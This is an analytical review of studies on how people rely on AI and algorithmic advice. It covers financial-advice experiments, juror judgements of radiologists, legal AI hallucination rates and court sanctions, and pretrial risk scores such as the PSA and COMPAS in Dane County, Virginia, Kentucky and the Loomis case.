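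On the last two decisions, people who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted the advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always given it. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes withheld advice (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. When their first choice had been wrong, the self-rated experts who always received advice accepted it less often as the experiment went on, while those whose AI sometimes withheld it did not.

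Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts tire of weighing advice against their own opinion. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that the lower effort explains only 2.3 points of the rise in acceptance. Because none of the advice was bad, the experiment can't show whether these people would also have accepted more wrong advice. They also weren't professionals, and a doctor may react differently when the AI is silent about a sick patient.

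### How jurors judge the order of work

Doctors also have to consider how their decisions will look in court. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented case. An AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood-thinning drug, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued. *Nature Health* published the final version on 10 March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

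Of 142 jurors who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 106 (74.7%) decided that she had breached her duty of care. Only 74 of the 140 jurors (52.9%) who read that she had looked at it twice, first without the AI and then with it, found a breach. Her mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions, so jurors seem to have given her credit for forming her own opinion first. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers expect double reading to take longer but reduce anchoring. The experiment didn't test whether double reading makes diagnoses more accurate.

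Fear of such verdicts can push a radiologist to agree with an AI however unsure it is. Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed, and missing a real one would be as harmful as acting on a false alarm. On medical grounds, she should overrule the flag if it is more likely to be wrong than right. But suppose a jury would find against her 75% of the time if she overruled a correct flag, and only 10% of the time if she followed a wrong one. If q is the chance that the flag is right, and the damages would be the same either way, overruling it is legally safer only when

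q × 0.75 < (1 − q) × 0.10

This is true when q is below about 12%. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid losing in court would therefore follow a flag with a stated confidence of 20% as readily as one with 90%. Reading the scan twice would lower the 75% to 53% but raise the cut-off only to about 16%.

The 10% in this example is invented, because the experiment covered only a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, it is unknown whether a double reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality. The pressure to agree is probably weaker when the AI reports no abnormality, since a radiologist who still suspects a bleed can usually order another test at little legal risk.

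An earlier experiment by the same team suggested that jurors blame a radiologist less if they know the AI's error rate. Keeping a record of the AI's confidence displayed with the scan might have a similar effect. If jurors learn that the AI gave only a 20% chance of bleeding, they can at least see why the radiologist overruled it.

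## What lawyers are shown and what they check

The jurors in the malpractice experiment were more lenient toward a radiologist who had first read the scan without the AI. Judges also expect lawyers to read cases themselves, and they fine lawyers who cite AI-supplied cases that nobody has read. Researchers have measured in some detail how often legal AI is wrong, but they know much less about how lawyers decide what to check.

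### What appears on the screen

A lawyer who asks a research tool whether her client can still sue over a faulty roof gets a few paragraphs of prose with links to statutes and cases. A drafting tool writes similar prose directly into a brief. A product may also attach a confidence label, which needs the same testing as any other confidence score. A confident tone is little evidence that an answer is correct. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a summary of published studies, reports that a large test of 2023 models found no correlation between expressed confidence and accuracy.

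A tool's answer doesn't show how reliable the tool is on that kind of question. One study in the LLRX summary tested general-purpose models on the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The rate of hallucinations (content that is invented or unsupported by the sources) was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. A lawyer asking about Sydney has more reason to check the answer than one asking about Los Angeles, but the two answers would look alike.

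The answer may also rest on law that has changed. In a law school exam, OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine, which the US Supreme Court had overruled a month after the model's training data ended. Lawyers check for this kind of error with a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a case.

Missing authorities are harder to catch. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls them errors of omission and points out that lawyers can find them only by redoing the research they wanted the tool to do. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore binding appellate decisions.

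Software can help find omissions when the source is a single document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that points out facts missing from a summary of a witness's testimony, as well as claims that the testimony doesn't support. The transcript contains everything the summary could have left out. An answer to a legal question can't be checked for omissions against a single document in this way, because a missing case could be anywhere in the law reports.

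### How often the tools are wrong

Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first preregistered test of vendors' claims that linking answers to a legal database would prevent hallucinations. LexisNexis, for example, had guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. The tools tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, counting both invented cases and real cases that the tool misdescribed or that didn't apply. Williams and Demir each still cite that range for commercial products in 2026.

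Three later tests measured different things. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports on a comparison of three legal research products with ChatGPT. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems, each combining a search method with an LLM, on EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft 92 legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations.

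| System | Failure rate | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, 2024 | 17% of answers | Invented, misdescribed or inapplicable authority |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, 2024 | 33% of answers | The same |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 43% of answers | The same |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, July 2025 | 19% to 22% of answers | Not substantially correct |
| ChatGPT with web search, July 2025 | 20% of answers | The same |
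| Eight research systems, 2026 | 8% to 48% of answers | At least one claim that the sources don't support |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.6% of citations | No such case, or a name and reference from two different cases |

The rows don't form a trend, because the questions and definitions differ. Rates also depend on whether they count claims or answers. On data protection law, the system with the lowest rate of unsupported claims had 1.5%, but its answers contained about 18 claims each, so 20% of them had at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims aren't always false. In another of the eight systems, 5.6% of claims lacked support on the same questions, but the evidence contradicted only 1.5%.

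Newer models aren't reliably better at citing. Liu and colleagues found that about 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, compared with 1.2% from the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024. The rate rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. If its errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which lawyers are less likely to recognise and will need longer to verify.

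Commercial tools still have trouble with broad surveys of the law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on unemployment law in all 50 US states, and they struggled to answer many of the core questions accurately and completely. STARA, a system designed around the structure of statutes, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes and found that many were correct. The answer key came from experts at a federal agency, who had missed some provisions. Some of the errors reported in other tests may therefore also be due to mistakes in the answer key.

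### Real cases that don't support the claim

A quick search exposes an invented case but misses some other errors. In one citation that Liu and colleagues collected, a ChatGPT model gave *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* the reference 995 F.2d 348, which belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* If software turned that reference into a link, it would open a real judgment, and a lawyer who didn't read the title would see nothing wrong.

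In other filings, the name and reference match a real case, but the case doesn't support the argument. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* as a ruling on what a plaintiff must show about the exact wording and origin of a defamatory statement. The case exists but contains no such ruling, and a link to it proves only that it exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should ask whether the authority supports this claim, in this court, at this date and at this stage of the proceedings. Lawyers have to ask the same questions, and they must read the case to answer them.

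AI can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It caught 84.4% of the errors, including 83.2% of the misdescribed cases but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55%. That implies that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer using it would have to look into about three false alarms for every two real errors. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-5 couldn't access case law or page numbers held in subscription databases.

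Court records show that misdescribed cases are common. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He had counted more than 1,200 by early April 2026, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Demir found 2,203 on 19 October, 1,264 of them from 2026, and Williams reports over 2,293. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

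These numbers can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. They also include filings by people who represented themselves, many of whom have no access to a legal database, and they cover only errors that a court noticed. A clerk can spot an invented case in a minute but has to read a real one to discover that the filing misdescribes it, so the true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher than 42%.

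### From a prompt to a fine

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana decision about a lawyer who filed false material despite a clear warning. The lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of a personal injury trial. A law clerk read the first draft and found fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, believed that it had, and filed the new version without reviewing it.

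Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either weren't in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In an order of 18 May 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and required him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. He still granted part of the motion.

The clerk's discovery was better than any confidence score because it concerned this particular document and was certainly right. The check failed when the lawyer took the problem back to Claude, which had caused it and whose second draft was not an independent check on the first. He needed to check the seven quotations against the decisions themselves, which would have taken perhaps an hour.

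Courts have recently imposed heavy sanctions on lawyers for false citations. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that in March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen false citations and misstatements. KIOS describes an order for a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Courts sometimes penalize the client too. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York court entered judgment against a party whose lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings, according to The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*.

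### What trials with law students found

Sanctions show only the failures. To find out whether AI improves legal work overall, researchers have run randomised trials with law students.

Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave legal tasks to 127 students. Some used Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources, some used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview without retrieval, and some worked without AI. LLRX reports that both tools made students much more productive. Students with o1-preview also produced better analysis, but their work contained hallucinations. Students with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

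This suggests that retrieval prevents errors that students would otherwise miss. The students with o1-preview could have looked up its citations, but they evidently didn't catch all the false ones. However, the two tools were built on different models, so the difference may not come from retrieval alone. The trial also used tools from late 2024. By July 2025, ChatGPT could search the web and scored about as well as the specialised products.

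The second trial, published in April 2026 by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, asked whether AI stops lawyers from thinking. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes four tasks for about 100 students:

1. They had up to 75 minutes to write a memo that combined five legal sources into one rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
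2. They answered six multiple-choice questions about the law, without AI or the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's situation. They could consult their first memo but not AI.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone used Gemini.

The study compared students who used AI from the outset with students who used it only for revision. The first group wrote better first memos and finished them faster. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, which probably refers to the score for that first memo. The researchers had predicted that the first group would understand the law less well afterwards, but found no such loss. That group also wrote better second memos, when nobody had AI.

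Schwarcz told Law360 that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework. A simpler explanation for at least part of their advantage is that they had a better first memo to consult. The multiple-choice test measures understanding more directly because nobody had notes, but with six questions it can detect only a large difference.

Revision went less well, and many memos got slightly worse under the 20-minute limit. The researchers advise lawyers not to turn to AI when they are tired or short of time. Gemini tended to improve weak memos and make strong ones worse. Some of that change would happen without AI, because a memo that scores very high has often been graded generously by chance, so its next score is likely to be lower even if the text hardly changes. The study had no group that revised without AI, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from Gemini.

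The Minnesota trial can't show whether students would notice an invented case, because they worked from five supplied sources. Students in both trials also had no client, opponent or judge to worry about, and had less experience than practicing lawyers in recognizing suspicious citations.

### Lawyers who hold back

Court sanctions document cases of over-reliance on AI, but courts don't record when lawyers ignore good AI advice. Surveys offer only indirect evidence of this under-reliance. Williams cites one in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and another that found organisation-wide use of about 40% in 2026. The first survey is from Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw and its AI tools and benefits if adoption appears widespread. In a third survey, of in-house legal leaders, 83% couldn't measure whether their AI spending was working.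 Among those who hadn't adopted AI, the main obstacle was not knowing which tools were useful.

Avoiding a tool for that reason is different from rejecting a right answer after seeing it, and may be sensible given the error rates in the table. But in the Vals test, lawyers who researched by hand scored 69%, while the four AI products scored between 78% and 81%. If those scores held in practice, a lawyer who refused to use them would get about ten more questions in every hundred wrong than the products would.

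That comparison makes the industry look somewhat better than it should. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are absent from the benchmark. The benchmark also compares AI tools with lawyers, whereas the useful comparison is between lawyers who use AI and lawyers who don't. Nobody has measured relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) for lawyers, so it isn't known whether they follow AI advice too often or too rarely.

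### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the uncertainty shown to lawyers and measured whether their decisions improved. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* comes closest. It recorded chatbots' confidence ratings for their wrong answers and surveyed 380 Indian law students, but it didn't show the students those ratings.

The survey asked students how often they checked AI-generated citations. Those who had come across several invented cases rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that students learn to check after a bad experience, but it is equally possible that students who check more find more invented cases. Of the students surveyed, 81.6% knew that filing an invented case could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

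Clinical experiments can fill part of the gap. Lawyers see much the same kind of output as the physicians who used CORA, so apparent support for a wrong answer probably misleads them too. Qazi and colleagues' results with physicians who had AI training also give reason to doubt that a three-hour course will solve the problem. It is therefore reasonable to expect that lawyers will miss some errors and that general warnings won't be enough.

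The studies of physicians can't show how many errors lawyers will miss or which display would help, partly because invented cases are quicker to expose than wrong diagnoses. The other side's lawyers also gain from finding a false citation in a brief. A lawyer might therefore check less because she expects someone else to catch the error, or more because she fears being caught. The physicians also read short passages and chose between a few listed answers, while a lawyer may need to find the sentence that matters in a footnote of a 60-page judgment.

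An experiment on lawyers wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give them research questions with agreed answers and an AI that is sometimes wrong, and show half of them a tested probability for each citation. They would record the lawyers' conclusions and also which cases they opened, to see whether they used the probabilities to choose what to read or relied on them instead of reading.

### Could a confidence signal shorten the check?

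The American Bar Association's (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 (2024) sets out US lawyers' duties when using generative AI. As Williams explains, it requires lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limits, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In principle, the opinion therefore allows lawyers to use a reliable confidence signal when deciding how much to check.

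Courts leave much less room when it comes to citations. In its March 2026 decision, the Sixth Circuit wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer hasn't personally "read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. Several states have written or proposed rules of their own:

- **New York** has offered judges a model rule since 1 June 2026. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who files a document must carefully review AI-assisted work and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material.
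- **Florida** requires filings to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).
- **Texas** has proposed that anyone who signs a filing thereby states that its citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated.
- **California**'s state bar has proposed that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

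A confidence signal might therefore reduce checking in work that never reaches a court, such as sorting thousands of documents by relevance. But the ABA's standard depends on testing, and Williams argues that the necessary evidence doesn't exist. Lawyers would need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies cover only the first, for particular tools at one point in time. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks aren't available, yet its guidelines tell lawyers to vet tools for reliability.

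For citations in a filing, even an excellent signal would leave too much risk. Suppose a tool marks 20 citations as 99% likely to be accurate, and the figure is perfectly calibrated. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

Few lawyers would sign a brief on those terms. She should also read the case under the rule for checking, because reading it costs less than the expected penalty. If a false citation costs its author $15,000, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of $150, while ten minutes of reading at $300 an hour costs $50.

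If the chance of error fell to 0.1%, the expected loss would be only $15, and by the same rule she should skip the reading. The courts' rule would still forbid that. The stricter duty makes sense because her own fine is only part of the damage. Opponents and court staff spend hours looking for cases that don't exist, and a client can lose because of them. A lawyer who hasn't read her authorities also can't answer a judge's questions about them, even if every citation is accurate.

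Demir's experiment gives an idea of how much reading a signal could save. The best way to combine an LLM with a decision model depended on how much worse a wrong citation was than an unnecessary review by a person. When a wrong citation counted as ten times worse, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. Demir acknowledges that he invented the figure of ten, and he had deliberately removed the right holding from nearly a third of the items. With fewer errors to find, the software would send fewer items to a person, but lawyers would still have a lot to read.

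Demir suggests using such signals to direct a lawyer's reading towards the answers most likely to be wrong. The lawyer would still read every case she cites, but she would start with the doubtful ones and give them the most time. This would save the most time at the research stage, when a tool may propose 40 cases and she will cite eight. The danger is that, close to a deadline, she reads only the three of those eight that are flagged as doubtful and cites the other five without reading them.

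## Risk scores and AI advice before judges

A risk score can forecast whether a defendant will come back to court, but the judge has to decide before anyone can check the forecast, whereas a lawyer can read a case before citing it. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one risk score in use that relied on modern machine learning, a system for parole decisions in Pennsylvania.

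### From a criminal record to a label

Developers build a risk score from the records of past defendants. They look for facts that were more common among people who later missed court or were arrested again, and assign points to each fact. The points in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) seem to come from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how much each fact raises the odds of an event.

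The PSA's scale for missed court dates needs very little arithmetic. A defendant gets:

- 1 point if another charge was already pending at the time of the arrest;
- 1 point for any earlier conviction;
- 2 points for one missed court date in the past two years, or 4 points for two or more;
- 1 point for a missed court date before that.

The total runs from 0 to 7, and a table converts it to a score from 1 to 6. Someone with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed date has 4 points, which gives a score of 4. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a further set of rules combined the PSA's scores with local policy to recommend either a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which is a deposit the defendant must pay to be released.

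To find out what a score of 4 means, somebody has to count how many released defendants with that score missed court, because the score is not itself a probability. The table shows these counts for 1,000 people in an invented county.

| Score | Label | People released | Missed court | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Low risk | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 3–4 | Moderate risk | 340 | 68 | 20% |
| 5–6 | High risk | 160 | 56 | 35% |

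A "high risk" defendant in this county is 3.5 times as likely to miss court as a "low risk" one, but will still probably appear. A judge who jailed everyone labelled "high risk" would hold 104 people who would have come to court and 56 who wouldn't. This would not prevent most absences, because 118 of the 174 people who missed court had lower scores.

The AUROC for these figures is 0.66, and real tools aren't much better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and the commercial score COMPAS, in which AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

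### What the label hides

Where to draw the line between "moderate" and "high" risk is a value judgement, like setting any threshold for action. One county might call a 35% risk high and another moderate, and a judge who sees only the word can't tell which cutoff applies.

A risk label also doesn't show how much data lies behind it, and a small county may have only a few high-scoring defendants. A large national sample would give a more precise figure, but it might not be accurate for that county. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) checked the PSA locally, in one South Dakota county, and broke down the results by race and gender.

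The event that a score predicts can also be ambiguous. A defendant who misses court may have fled or just missed a bus. A new arrest depends on police activity as well as crime, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies of missed court dates. Scores can also leave out relevant facts. The Intercept (2020) reports that Kentucky's tool treated people without a permanent address as unlikely to return to court, although a manager at the Bail Project, a charity, said that her homeless clients did return with the charity's help.

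### Errors that nobody can see

Researchers can't see what jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes it hard to tell whether risk scores improve decisions. They call this the selective labels problem. They can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't on file, such as a threat the defendant made in court.

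Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how a randomised trial can avoid this problem. For example, a court could randomly divide 2,000 defendants into two equal groups and show judges the scores for only one group.

| Result | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
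| Cash bail | 260 | 260 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have avoided a new arrest on a signature bond. But random assignment makes the groups alike, so the total number of people who would avoid a new arrest on a signature bond should be about the same in each group. If that total is 750, judges imposed needless bail on 150 people without the score and 140 with it. If it is 800, the figures are 200 and 190. Either way, the score prevented 10 needless bail decisions and 10 signature bonds that ended in a new arrest.

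The method measures the difference in errors between the two groups but not the total in either. It also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if hearing the score from a judge changed a defendant's behaviour.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to a trial in Dane County, the first to test a risk score on real judicial decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the court a printout of it only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. Court commissioners, who act as judges at these first hearings, made the decisions. They always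 had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

The table shows how often the commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 1,891 cases from the interim data.

| PSA recommendation | Decisions that matched, PSA hidden | Decisions that matched, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
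| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Either | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Commissioners agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, so the high agreement rate doesn't by itself show heavy reliance. Showing them the PSA removed only about a fifth of the disagreements. They imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the PSA changed who got cash bail more than how many people did.

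These changes did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in needless bail or in signature bonds followed by a new arrest. Seeing the PSA also did not seem to help commissioners choose which recommendations to override.

Following the PSA's recommendations every time would probably have been worse. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following it would have led to significantly more needless bail. They can give only a range for the error rates because nobody tried that policy. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest, the commissioners' own judgement was better than the PSA's recommendations. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better.

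In an earlier version of the data, Imai and colleagues found signs that the PSA made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. The PSA had little effect on racial differences.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when commissioners saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they didn't. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, time in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

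Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, because people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. If so, commissioners had weak evidence for demanding money from 13 more people in every 100 with a score of 5, which would be a form of over-reliance. Selective labels could explain part of the pattern, though. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, those who got out would look safer than their scores implied.

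The other explanation is that bail has little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that it deters only about 5% of defendants. If the PSA changed 6 decisions in 100, only about 3 defendants in 1,000 would have behaved differently, too few for the trial to detect. Crime rates are therefore a poor test of whether the score improved the commissioners' judgement.

Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

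### Judges who want something else

A judge may agree with a forecast and still reject the recommendation. In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that courts could divert low-risk offenders from prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion. Their scores were nearly the same, so a sudden difference in their sentences must have come from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

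The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it covered. They also seemed to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what automation bias would produce. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

Judges' treatment of young people explains part of this. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. If Virginia's judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by only 4. A judge who decides not to incarcerate a 19-year-old with a high score may accept that he is likely to reoffend, so it would be a mistake to count her decision as under-reliance.

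Other departures are harder to defend. Judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The scores didn't clearly change racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

In the published version of their paper (2024), Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strictly following the risk scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of sentencing, which cannot be determined by measuring how much judges rely on the scores.

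### The same score, a different bail

Kentucky has given defendants risk scores since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for lower-risk defendants. Judges already had the scores, so the economist Albright could study the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the scores. She compared cases above and below the risk cut-off for the recommendation, before and after the change.

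A recommendation can protect a judge as well as provide a forecast. Albright argues that when a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake does the judge less harm if she can point out that she followed official advice. Bail decisions changed after June 2011, which fits this explanation, because the recommendation should have had no effect if it mattered only as a forecast. A judge could therefore follow a score more often without trusting it any more than before.

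Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The Intercept cites a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Giving judges a frequency instead, such as "20 of 100 people with this score missed court", might leave less room for interpretation, but this is a guess.

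Kentucky judges ignored most of the advice. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the state's release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. If the recommendations were sound, this suggests that judges relied on them far too little, though these figures don't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

### Scores as a check on judges

The case for risk scores starts with how judges decide without them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule that used only two facts best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. They also cite asylum cases in which judges' decisions varied enormously even though courts had assigned them at random.

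The strongest evidence comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who used the random assignment of cases to judges to get round the selective labels problem. Some judges release defendants whom stricter colleagues would jail, and how these defendants behave shows what those jailed by stricter judges might have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done.

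Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the risk range rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. In a simulation, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could do so while reducing racial disparities.

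But that simulation replaced the judges, and its machine-learning model was more sophisticated than the PSA. Results are much weaker in courts where judges can ignore the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies that found small falls in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Some judges also have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges jailed more people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Banning overrides would therefore stop the better judges from using what they know, but leaving every decision to discretion would allow the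 others to keep making the same mistakes.

Even an accurate risk label can produce unequal error rates across groups. Suppose police rearrest 300 of 1,000 people in group A and 150 of 1,000 in group B. A tool labels 300 people in A and 150 in B as high risk, and half of those labelled in each group are rearrested, so the label means the same thing for both groups. But the tool wrongly labels 150 of the 700 people in group A who are not rearrested (21%), compared with 75 of 850 in group B (9%). When rearrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can equalise both the meaning of the label and the rates of error. A score can make judges more consistent, but someone still has to decide which of these two kinds of equality matters more.

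### The warnings required by *Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered some of these problems in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw his COMPAS scores. He objected that the developer kept its method secret, so he couldn't challenge the scores. The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings in any presentence report that contains the scores:

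- The developer has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

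These warnings are the same for every defendant. They advise caution, but don't include how often people with the defendant's score reoffend or whether that score is likely to be wrong.

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on almost 900 Americans with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions about bail. The participants weren't judges, and *Loomis* concerned sentencing rather than bail. Still, the result is similar to that of the income experiment, in which an AI's overall accuracy had little effect on people's decisions.

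### LLMs in the judge's chambers

An LLM can offer a judge reasons as well as a rating. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an openly available model from 2024, the recorded facts about each Dane County defendant that the PSA uses. They asked it to choose between release and cash bail and to explain its choice. Llama 3 would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did, without significantly reducing the number of releases that ended in misconduct.

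This test used the LLM in place of the judge, so it doesn't show how a judge would respond to the LLM's explanations. Newer models might also do better. A judge might notice that the explanations rested on a few lines of criminal record, or she might find them persuasive, as lay people did when an LLM explained a wrong diagnosis of a mole. The Dane County results don't show which is more likely, because a PSA score comes without an argument.

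In October 2025 letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate said that members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help prepare court orders. The judges later withdrew those orders because of errors.

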